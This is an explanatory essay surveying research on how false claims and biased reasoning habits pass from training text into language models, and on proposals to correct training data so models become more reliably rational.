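# Correcting unwarranted beliefs in training data to make language models more rational

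## What the proposal is and what it assumes

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text how text tends to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people consult them about medicine, money, history and the news. The text comes from the internet and other sources, and most of it records what people think. It contains astrology, miracle cures, conspiracy theories and a good deal of careless argument, as well as physics and geography. Some researchers therefore propose to correct what models learn from by removing false claims, adding arguments against them, or training the model further on accurate and consistent examples. They want a model whose beliefs and judgments people can rely on for a given purpose, but they don't expect it to be perfectly rational.

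### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those probabilities match the text as closely as possible. After "the capital of France is", a trained model gives "Paris" a high probability because such sentences usually continue that way. The procedure never checks whether the text is true, so a model trained on a corpus full of horoscopes learns to continue horoscopes well.

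Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, answers or rewards. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the original model's weights so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that raters can reward qualities unrelated to how likely the wording is, such as truthfulness. Gains in capability increasingly come from refinements after the initial training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific report of that name. Developers can try to correct a model during either the initial training or fine-tuning.

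### Correcting claims and correcting reasoning

The proposal in *Can a Hallucinating Model help in Reducing Human "Hallucination"?* (Sundaram and Alwar, 2024) grew out of an inconsistency in how three chat models of the time answered a questionnaire about unwarranted beliefs. By Sundaram and Alwar's estimate, the models did better than the average person, but their answers did not reliably flip when the researchers negated the statements. The paper calls this "unstable rationality", after unstable equilibrium in mechanics, in which the slightest push moves an object away from its resting position.

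They traced the instability to the data. If a training set *D* often contains both a proposition *p* and its negation, they conjectured, the model will come to believe some proposition together with its negation. In their notation, with *B* for "the model believes that":

(p ∈ D) ∧ (¬p ∈ D) → ∃p (Bp ∧ B¬p)

Taken literally, the formula is too strong, because it implies that a single contradiction anywhere in the corpus guarantees a contradictory belief. In the surrounding text, Sundaram and Alwar refer to frequent inconsistency, which is more plausible, and they call for experiments to test the claim. They suggest using factually consistent training data and also giving models common unwarranted beliefs along with the arguments against them. They concede that a purely rational training set would not reflect the complexity of language and its many contexts. They write that true rationality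 may be unattainable in the current framework, but that careful pretraining or fine-tuning could nudge a model towards "good enough rationality".

The proposal takes two forms. One is to correct false claims, so that the data no longer teach, for example, that vaccines cause autism. The best-known advocate of this form is Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes his plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what is missing and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide what counts as an error, as Musk's request for "divisive facts" from the public shows. Axios expects governments and businesses to build models that sway answers on matters such as territorial disputes. A model may also be bad at correcting the data. Adair's *Elon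 Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) criticizes the accuracy of Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, although it says AI is good at finding obscure details.

The other form of the proposal is to correct the reasoning that models learn from the data. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes a fault that deleting false sentences would not obviously fix: a model may rate the same argument differently depending on who is said to have made it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.359 on average when the prompt attributed it to the antiwar group CODEPINK, and at 0.639 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans. The gap was much smaller for a civil-rights argument, which scored 0.742 and 0.721 under the same two names. Loi proposes an explicit set of norms for how AI systems form and express beliefs. The norms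 would allow some attention to sources, because who is speaking, and what they stand to lose by it, is real evidence when nobody can check a claim directly. But they would require a system to judge the source separately from the argument.

Adding arguments against false beliefs partly fits both forms. A text that explains why homeopathy fails in controlled trials corrects a claim and gives an example of weighing evidence.

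### What makes a belief unwarranted

In *Epistemically unwarranted beliefs scale, development and evidence of validity*, Ferrer-Urbina, Elgueta and colleagues (2025) define "epistemically unwarranted beliefs", a term from psychology, as beliefs that so far lack empirical support. According to *Correlations Among High School Students' Beliefs about Conspiracy, Authoritarianism, and Scientific Literacy*, the psychologist Lobato and colleagues, who introduced the concept, judge claims against the "totality of evidence". Sundaram and Alwar likewise judge a belief against humanity's collective knowledge, so a believer's ignorance does not make it warranted.

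Paranormal beliefs concern phenomena that conflict with what is known about nature, such as premonitions, ghosts or lucky numbers. Pseudoscientific beliefs look scientific but lack scientific support. Examples are homeopathy and the idea that most people use only a tenth of their brain. *Individual differences in associative/semantic priming* also includes lie detection by polygraph. Conspiratorial beliefs explain events by secret plots, such as the claim that somebody planned the COVID-19 pandemic. Bensley, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2021), in *The Generality of Belief in Unsubstantiated Claims*, add everyday misconceptions about the mind, which sound like common sense but contradict research. One is that venting anger reduces aggression, which it generally does not. Another is that people learn better when teaching matches their "learning style". Controlled studies have not consistently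 shown this, though 90% of one sample of psychology students believed it.

These kinds overlap. The claim that the moon landing was faked is both a conspiracy theory and a pseudoscientific claim, since moon rocks refute it. Bensley and colleagues looked for an attribute common to all the kinds and found only a lack of compelling evidence. Some claims have no support from controlled studies, while others conflict with the historical record, mathematics or logic. A list of suspect topics would therefore make a bad filter. Some conspiracy theories are also true. For example, al-Qaeda conspired to carry out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

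"Unwarranted" also differs from "false". A belief based on good evidence can be false, and a lucky guess can be true but unwarranted. Deleting every false sentence from a corpus would still leave the lucky guesses and the habit of guessing in it.

### Two kinds of rationality, and how much is enough

Epistemic rationality means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and one another, and revising them properly when the evidence changes. Instrumental rationality means choosing what serves one's goals. The two are connected because plans rest on beliefs, and *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the pursuit of outcomes as dependent on true and justified beliefs. But a belief can serve someone's goals without being epistemically rational. Hofweber and colleagues imagine a person who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant. The belief may make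 them more confident in the kitchen, but it is still defective. Similarly, a chatbot that pleases its users by agreeing with their horoscopes may serve a commercial goal very well without being epistemically rational. The proposal to correct training data aims first at epistemic rationality.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* also draws on the economist Herbert Simon, whose idea of bounded rationality accounts for limits on thinking, and on the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who describes a kind of rationality that agents have in degrees and never fully reach. If rationality comes in degrees, it makes sense to call a model "good enough." As a first definition, a model is rational enough when its beliefs and judgments meet a stated standard of reliability for a stated use. A system that answers questions about drug doses must rarely be wrong about them and must give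 the same answer however a patient words the question. Its beliefs about the Loch Ness monster could be less reliable without much harm.

### Whether a model has beliefs at all

For this proposal, a model's belief is a claim that the model treats as true across many questions and tasks. This definition assumes nothing about whether the model is conscious. Loi uses "belief" similarly, to describe how systems respond.

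In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether describing models as having beliefs helps predict their behavior. They took 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they gave a model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. From some of the answers they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. With highly capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The results were much worse for weak models. Smolin and Wilder grant that someone could accept all these figures and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also tested only one-off decisions about yes-or-no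 unknowns. For a proposal about reliability, though, the concept of belief mainly has to be useful for prediction.

Another result limits what better data could do. In two models, about half of the variation in the probabilities stated for a case was associated with the particular reasoning the model had just generated. Training data shape what all copies of a model have in common, so they only indirectly affect the conclusions a model forms while reasoning.

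Hofweber and colleagues argue that belief requires more than carrying information or predicting well. A dictionary and animal tracks in the snow both carry information about the world, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, but hold that such a state would be a belief because of its standard of correctness, since a false belief is defective in a way that a false imagining is not. In a model that has only been pretrained, the function of internal states is to predict text, and a false picture of the world that predicts text well fulfills that function. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs in the strict sense and is arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational.

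Truth can also become the standard if raters reward truthful answers during fine-tuning, a camera connects the model to its surroundings, or developers select the pretraining text for its truth. In the last case, Hofweber and colleagues require that the text be chosen because it is true, so text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. This requirement bears directly on the proposal, but two models that learned from the same true sentences in the same way would give the same answers, even if developers had selected the text for its truth in only one case. Hofweber and colleagues therefore explain what counts as a fault in a model, but leave open whether curation removes it.

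### Why a model ought to be coherent

Once a model has beliefs, norms of coherence may apply to them. The simplest forbids believing *p* and not-*p* together. Others concern credence, the strength of a belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in *p* by asking it whether *p* is the case and adding up the probabilities of all the ways to assent, *as(p)*, and of all the ways to dissent, *ds(p)*:

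cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The definition excludes evasive replies. It does not guarantee that a model's credences in *p* and not-*p* sum to 1, so a model can violate the norm that they should.

The philosopher James Joyce showed that anyone who aims at accuracy has a reason to have coherent credences. Inaccuracy can be measured by adding up the squared distance between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores are better. A model with credence 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p* scores 0.45 if *p* is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1, score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate in both cases. For any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.

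Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model should have coherent beliefs if developers have fine-tuned it for truthfulness, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. They accept that this demand does not apply to a model that has only been through pretraining. Such a model is supposed to learn its training data, which, unlike the world people learn from, contain contradictions. The weak point in the argument is the link between fine-tuning and truth, since human raters reward what they believe to be true, and the paper acknowledges this.

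The reply also leaves a practical problem. A fine-tuned model that contradicts itself may be failing to be rational or may have accurately learned incoherent text. To find out which, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text whose coherence they control. Nobody can do this for ordinary corpora, because even the simplest kind of consistency check, on formulas of propositional logic, has no known efficient general method. In a companion experiment with partly artificial text, the same group found that a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its data, which gives some support for correcting the data. Existing models may in any case be only moderately incoherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the models it measured, but the adjustments needed to reach the nearest coherent set of beliefs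 were mostly modest.

### Two diagnoses of bad belief in people

Which form of correction looks more promising depends partly on why people hold unwarranted beliefs, and researchers disagree about why they do. Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, calls a belief bad when the evidence is overwhelmingly against it and the believer is well placed to know this. Many psychologists blame motivated reasoning, in which people assess evidence leniently when it supports a view they like. Some philosophers blame intellectual vices such as closed-mindedness, arrogance or gullibility. Levy, a philosopher, rejects both as the main cause. Levy argues that nobody can personally verify climate science or the safety of vaccines, and that even scientists take most of their own field on trust. On this account, it is rational for people to believe what trusted sources tell them, but some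 people live in a polluted environment where unreliable sources look trustworthy.

Some data support the rival diagnosis. Among 634 Chilean adults, nearly all of them students, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues found fewer unwarranted beliefs in people who did better on a test of cognitive reflection, the ability to suppress an obvious but wrong answer. The standardised effect was −0.55 for paranormal beliefs, −0.30 for pseudoscience and −0.18 for conspiracy theories. A survey at one point in time cannot show that reflection prevents such beliefs, but their paper also cites interventions that trained reflection and reduced them. *Believers in pseudoscience present lower evidential criteria* also supports this diagnosis, as does *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, which reviews studies that connect both kinds of belief with intuitive, less analytical thinking.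 The effect of reflection is weakest for conspiracy theories, where Levy's explanation based on trust fits best.

The two sides also interpret contradictory answers differently. Bensley and colleagues cite a British study in which people who endorsed one conspiracy theory about Princess Diana's death often endorsed others that contradicted it, and some who suspected foul play also endorsed the claim that she was still alive. Such answers look like very poor reasoning, but Levy suspects that many are insincere. In a survey of 1,044 Australians, Levy's team included an invented theory about an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons bred by the Canadian military. Of those who endorsed the raccoon theory, 56% also agreed both that the coronavirus does not exist and that 5G networks spread it, compared with fewer than 2% of those who rejected the theory. If jokes and shows of loyalty explain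 much of what people profess, a web corpus also contains many of them, and a model trained to predict the next token learns them along with sincere testimony.

Levy's diagnosis favours correcting a language model's training data. Levy thinks people are protected by giving more weight to competent and well-meaning informants, but a model in pretraining lacks this protection and has only testimony to learn from. Levy also doubts that courses in critical thinking help much outside the classroom. The other diagnosis favours training judgment, because a careless or closed-minded reasoner will go wrong even with good sources. If unreliable testimony were the only problem, a model trained on clean text would need no separate training in reasoning. But if models also pick up bad habits of inference from text, that model would still form unwarranted beliefs about subjects the cleaned text never mentioned.

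## How false claims and biased habits pass from text into a model

### Why prediction favours common falsehoods

Suppose that the words "if you break a mirror, you will have" continue with "seven years of bad luck" in a fraction *q* of the training texts where they occur, and in some other way in the rest. If a model gives the superstition probability *p*, its average penalty on those texts is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

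which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Lowering *p* because the superstition is false would make the model worse at predicting the corpus.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an "imitative falsehood" as a false answer that is likely given the training text. It contrasts these with errors such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643). A model makes that kind of error because it has not learned its training text well enough, so a larger model should make fewer of them, but imitative falsehoods should become more common as models fit the text better.

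To test this, they wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

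Lin and colleagues made the questions hard on purpose. For 437 of them, they tested candidates on GPT-3 and discarded those it reliably got right, so the 58% is a poor guide to error rates in everyday use. Two checks suggest that the failures came from the misconceptions themselves rather than from odd wording. When the researchers changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, larger models did better than smaller ones, as they usually do. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the results.

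The trend with size did not last. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a follow-up in which truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. In a *ConflictScore* (2026) experiment, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored about 85 on the benchmark, although it had retrieved documents to use and GPT-3 did not. Models now often give the true answer even where the false one is widespread on the web, so a claim's frequency cannot be the only thing that affects whether a model repeats it.

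### What repetition does

How often a claim appears in training text still matters a great deal, even for facts a model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on texts about 52 well-established facts. Some texts stated the fact correctly, and others stated a plausible falsehood, for example that hockey players hit a rubber ball rather than a puck. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic prose.

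When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% up, which does not match its detailed results.) Typically 25 to 35% of answers matched neither the true nor the false version, and that proportion changed little as the false text increased, so the extra false text mostly turned correct answers into false ones. At an even mix, between a third and a half of the answers were still correct.

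Models' answers about individual facts tended to flip suddenly, after long stretches of training with no apparent change. With only false texts, answers shifted visibly after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Soon after a flip, models could produce fluent justifications for the wrong answer, such as helium having four protons. When the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, correct answers also declined, but more replies were ambiguous and fewer matched the false English version.

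The additional training contained only the 52 facts and their false counterparts, so "10% false" means that 10% of what the model saw about the subject during the update was false. One false page about hockey among the billions of pages in a web corpus would not have this effect. But the share of false text could easily be this high for an obscure topic, such as a minor healing crystal, because believers may be almost the only people who write about it.

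### Clues to who is writing

A model can also predict text better by inferring what sort of author wrote it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of vaccine safety, about which the US Centers for Disease Control and the conspiracy site InfoWars make different claims. A page in the style of a health agency will probably make the agency's claims. If authors who are right about vaccines also tend to be right about the climate, and share a way of writing, the model can learn to represent reliable authors as a group, which the researchers call a "truthful persona". On this account, a chatbot answers truthfully when its fine-tuning and the question lead it to continue as a reliable author would.

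They tested this on Alpaca, a small fine-tuned model. A simple classifier, given only the model's internal state before it answered, predicted somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be true. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Truthfulness, as scored by an automated judge, rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions, which do not have popular wrong answers, produced no improvement, so practice at answering questions did not cause the gain.

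The gain may be narrower than it appears from those numbers. The questions in TruthfulQA are similar to one another, and "no" is often the right answer, according to the paper. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a much clearer effect, lowering the score to 31%.

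Their experiment with arithmetic shows more clearly what the training data must contain. They trained small models from scratch on equations that each carried the name of a simulated author. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For instance, one operator's true meaning was addition, so applying it to 3 and 2 gave 5, while its false meaning was subtraction, which gave 1. In one version of the data, some authors used the true meaning of nearly every operator and others almost never did. Given an author who had been right about three operators and had never used the fourth, a model trained on this data predicted that the author would use the fourth correctly. In the other version, each of the main authors was right about a different pair of operators. The model had still seen the true meaning of every operator, but it no longer predicted that an author who was right about the others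 would be right about the new one. Correct statements scattered among authors who are otherwise wrong may therefore teach a model the facts without teaching it which kind of author to follow.

The style of a text can affect which claims a model favors, even when no author is named. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, universities and employers. They wrote five texts for each version, so that neither was more frequent, and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta, on all of them. When one version was written in newspaper style and the other in social media style, the model gave the newspaper-style claim the higher probability in 60.7% of the tests. It favored claims from well-spelled text over claims from badly spelled text in 59.5%. These effects are moderate, since chance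 would be 50%. The preference for newspaper style was stronger in larger models.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour a feature of text when text with that feature tends to agree with other text. To test this, they attributed claims to two groups of invented newspapers, which the model could not have learned about in pretraining. When the rest of the data backed both groups equally, the model had no preference. When the data backed one group more often, the model also favoured that group's claims about people for whom it had no other evidence. They could erase old preferences in the same way, by changing the level of agreement. The model therefore learns to use agreement with the majority as a cue, which is a good guide to truth only where the majority is right.

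*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found that such a record also affects later learning. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements tagged with one of two random strings. Statements with one tag always agreed with the rest of the data, and statements with the other never did. In a second round of training, the model saw new statements, each with one of the two tags, and had nothing to check them against. It absorbed more from those with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. On a more direct test, a tag that the model had never seen before did even better than the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. A later section describes how developers can also add such labels on purpose.

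When documents in the prompt conflict, finished models are similarly influenced by both the source of a claim and its repetition. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models and found that they favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model it tested consistently favoured reliable sources over unreliable ones. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but a common error was to identify a source as unreliable early in their reasoning and rely on it later anyway.

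These cues put a badly spelled post about a conspiracy theory at a disadvantage, but a preference for formal prose could help pseudoscience, which imitates the look of science with journals, citations and technical vocabulary. None of these experiments directly tested whether the preference favours pseudoscience.

### How a network can represent truth

In many models, researchers can tell true statements from false ones using the network's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes while processing a sentence. If we treat each list as a point in space, true and false statements lie largely on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and the same boundary works across quite different subjects. This is called a linear truth encoding. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) investigated why training would produce one when nobody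 tells the model which statements are true.

They propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second. As evidence, they counted labelled events in 2,913 news articles. About 2.1% of the events were "certainly false", and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were spread randomly across articles. But labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an event can be labelled "false" because the article correctly reports that a merger fell through. The count is therefore weak evidence about mistaken writers.

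The toy version of the argument is more precise. Each training example contains two facts, such as the capital of France followed by the nationality of Churchill. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise random answers replace both. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of example it is reading can reduce its average penalty on the second. If there are very many possible answers, the saving approaches

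H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is one bit when half the examples are correct, and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, small models learned the distinction, but late. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and the boundary between true and false appeared only after about 7,500.

Llama3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, behaved as the theory predicts. The correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.5 times more probable after two true sentences than after two false ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the model's internal state towards the "true" side, the correct ending tended to become more probable again.

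In the toy model, though, "true" only means the answer that the training data usually give for that subject. If nine texts in ten said that Churchill was Belgian, the encoding would mark "Belgian" as true. A developer could still use the encoding to find claims that conflict with most of the corpus, but it alone would not reveal a falsehood that most of the corpus repeats.

### Correct answers against random and consistent errors

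Style, source and neighbouring claims all help to sort truth from falsehood. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training favours the truth without any of these cues. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, while in others a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type.

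Researchers usually measure a model's preference for correct answers by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This can mislead when there are many possible errors. Suppose half of the solutions to a problem in the training text are correct, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of ten errors a probability of 0.05. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any single error, so it wins every pairwise comparison. But the errors have a combined probability of 0.5, the same as their share of the training text.

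Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

In the example, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.5, so the apparent preference disappears. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its corpus scores 50% however many errors are possible. The results below are for the main corpora, averaged over four training runs. Pairwise accuracy is how often the correct solution beat the one error that the corpus contained.

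| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | Random errors: share of correct answer | One false rule: share of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the models favoured correct answers over random errors by nine points. On a second corpus, made with a different generator, the score at that size was 59.4%. Smaller models spread some probability over answers that never occurred in training, and the formula counts all of it as false, so their low shares do not mean that they favoured errors. Even on a related corpus without errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1%.

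Against a consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter strings get more probability. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the figures were 46.7 to 49.3%. Here frequency decided the matter. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models favoured it in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%. (With a single false answer per problem, the pairwise test is fair.)

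Krestnikov has withdrawn a claim from an earlier version of the paper, which explained the preference for truth by compression. The claim was that a model can store one correct rule in less space than thousands of unrelated errors, so it should resist false systems more strongly the more complicated they are. Replacing one false rule with two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, which had looked like strong support, but the share of the correct answer barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Making a single false rule more complicated, with up to 64 constants to store, did not raise the share either.

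How predictable the errors are seems to matter more. In another experiment, each problem had about 17 possible errors, and a rule chose which went into the corpus. When the choice depended on a single visible digit, so that a model could learn the rule, the correct answer's share was 43 to 45%, compared with 54 to 57% when the choice was random. The gap persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. It is unclear what the lower share means, because the correct answer was still more probable than the error in the corpus, and the models may only have become less confident about the arithmetic.

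The main result has one exception, a false rule that got only the first multiplication in each problem wrong, by a fixed amount. This rule lost to the correct answer, which had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov notes that the rest of each derivation stayed correct but offers no other explanation, so it remains open which properties of a false rule allow it to survive.

A model may partly discount the scattered mistakes of students who guess at a chemistry question, but pseudoscience may be harder to discount because its claims follow consistent patterns. Homeopathy holds that like cures like and that dilution makes a remedy stronger, and a model that has learned these principles can predict what a homeopath will say about a new remedy. Thousands of astrology books assign much the same temperaments to the star signs. If the result carried over to pseudoscience, more training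 on the same mixture would not gradually remove such systems from the model, and a filter that looks for scattered disagreement would miss them.

But experiments with toy mathematics are only weak evidence for this. In Krestnikov's corpora, the false rule appeared in half the texts on its subject, had the same form as the true one, and didn't need to be consistent with anything else. The literature on chemistry and medicine is much larger than the literature on homeopathy, and parts of it refute homeopathy by name. Homeopathy's claims about dilution also conflict with what is written about molecules in the same corpus, and its practitioners disagree about remedies, so it isn't very consistent itself. The nearest test with natural text replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme, for example changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models favoured the original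 paragraph in 46 to 49% of pairs, which means they showed no preference for it. These falsehoods are still artificial, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

### How consistent authors produce an inconsistent model

Even a corpus without a single confused author can produce a confused model. Suppose that three authors write about the heights of Ana, Ben and Cal. The first believes that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben taller than Cal. The second ranks them Ben, Cal, Ana, and the third Cal, Ana, Ben. Each ranking is consistent, but a vote on each sentence separately gives a strange result:

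| Author | Ana is taller than Ben | Ben is taller than Cal | Cal is taller than Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | no |
| Second | no | yes | yes |
| Third | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The three majority claims form a cycle, so no set of heights could make them all true. Philosophers and economists call this a discursive dilemma. A model that matches frequencies would give each claim a probability of about 2/3, and so treat all three as more likely true than not.

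Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, showed that a small language model's degree of belief in a sentence can be close to the proportion of authors in its training data who accept it. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors and trained a separate model on each society's texts. Each author had a consistent ranking of up to 200 objects and wrote truthful, logically ordered texts in a tiny artificial language. The match was close when most authors had an opinion on the sentence that they could express. When few did, the model's degree of belief and the proportion could differ a good deal.

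To measure incoherence, they took sets of three sentences that cannot all be true and added the two lowest degrees of belief. A total above 1 counts as a violation. The three sentences about Ana, Ben and Cal give 2/3 + 2/3, which exceeds 1 by a third. Some models violated as many as one in five of the constraints they checked, and models trained on text from societies with more circular majorities tended to have more violations (the correlation was 0.54). This correlation leaves much of the variation unexplained and doesn't establish a cause, but Betz and Richardson could find no other explanation for it.

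Sundaram and Alwar conjecture that models become inconsistent because their data contain both a claim and its negation. This example extends the conjecture by showing that the fault need not lie in any one document. Each of the three authors' texts would pass a check for consistency, and the model would still end up with the circle. Correcting false claims would help here, because authors who knew who is tallest would agree. It would help less where the evidence leaves room for reasonable disagreement.

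The researchers also found a partial remedy that doesn't require changing the corpus. They had each model write out what followed from a few of its own beliefs, then trained it on the result, and repeated this many times. In one group of societies, this reduced violations from about 15% to less than 4%. The procedure made the models more coherent, but nobody can say whether it made them more accurate, because the simulation contained no true ranking. It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to natural language. Real texts carry clues about their authors, and a model that uses those clues could follow one author's view instead of averaging over everyone's. Still, the researchers did find a similar circular ordering in XLM-RoBERTa, an ordinary language model of the time, which placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw.

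### Where biased habits of judgment come from

A model can also make poor judgments without believing anything false. A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something irrelevant, as when a doctor prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models show many such biases, and developers need to know at which stage of training they arise.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether biases come from fine-tuning data by swapping that data between two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each normally has its own collection of instructions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned both models on both collections, running each combination three times with different random choices, such as the order of the examples. They then scored every resulting model on 32 biases, measuring how far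 an irrelevant change to a question moved its answers. If the biases came from the fine-tuning data, models that shared a collection should have had similar scores.

Instead, the scores grouped mainly by pretrained model. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. The pretraining value is statistically significant but low, so the groups overlapped considerably. When the researchers compared answers scenario by scenario, the fine-tuning data also had a significant effect, though a smaller one than pretraining (0.034 against 0.066). They found the same pattern in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned.

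Fine-tuning nevertheless revealed the biases. One of the 32 is a form of belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects whether someone accepts the argument for it as valid. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero on it. After fine-tuning on its usual data, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, a shift in the opposite direction. Most of the models fine-tuned on the other model's data still shifted in the direction associated with their own pretrained model. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would therefore have seen almost no sign of the tendency that fine-tuning exposed.

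It is not clear whether the models copied these habits from human writing. OLMo and T5 were pretrained on different text, but they also differ in size, architecture and the exact form of their pretraining task, and any of these could affect how they respond to a misleading question. Llama2 and Mistral are more alike in design, so the text is a more plausible cause in their case. Itzhak and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism, and they list the composition of the corpus, its filtering and the way it is split into tokens as candidates. Their experiment also used general collections of instructions, so it does not show that fine-tuning designed to reduce a bias would fail. A more direct test would pretrain the same model on different corpora and then fine-tune every copy on the same data, which they considered but rejected as too expensive.

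## Testing whether a model holds a false belief

Researchers who change a model's training text also need a way to find out what the model believes afterwards. They can ask it directly, give it a psychological questionnaire, set it a task in which the belief would matter, argue with it, or examine its internal activity. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and none is conclusive alone.

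### Direct questions

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) gave four models 50 popular myths, such as the idea that handwriting reveals personality. The models had to answer "true" or "false" and then explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. The human figures, from an earlier study of psychology students, were 51% and 63%.

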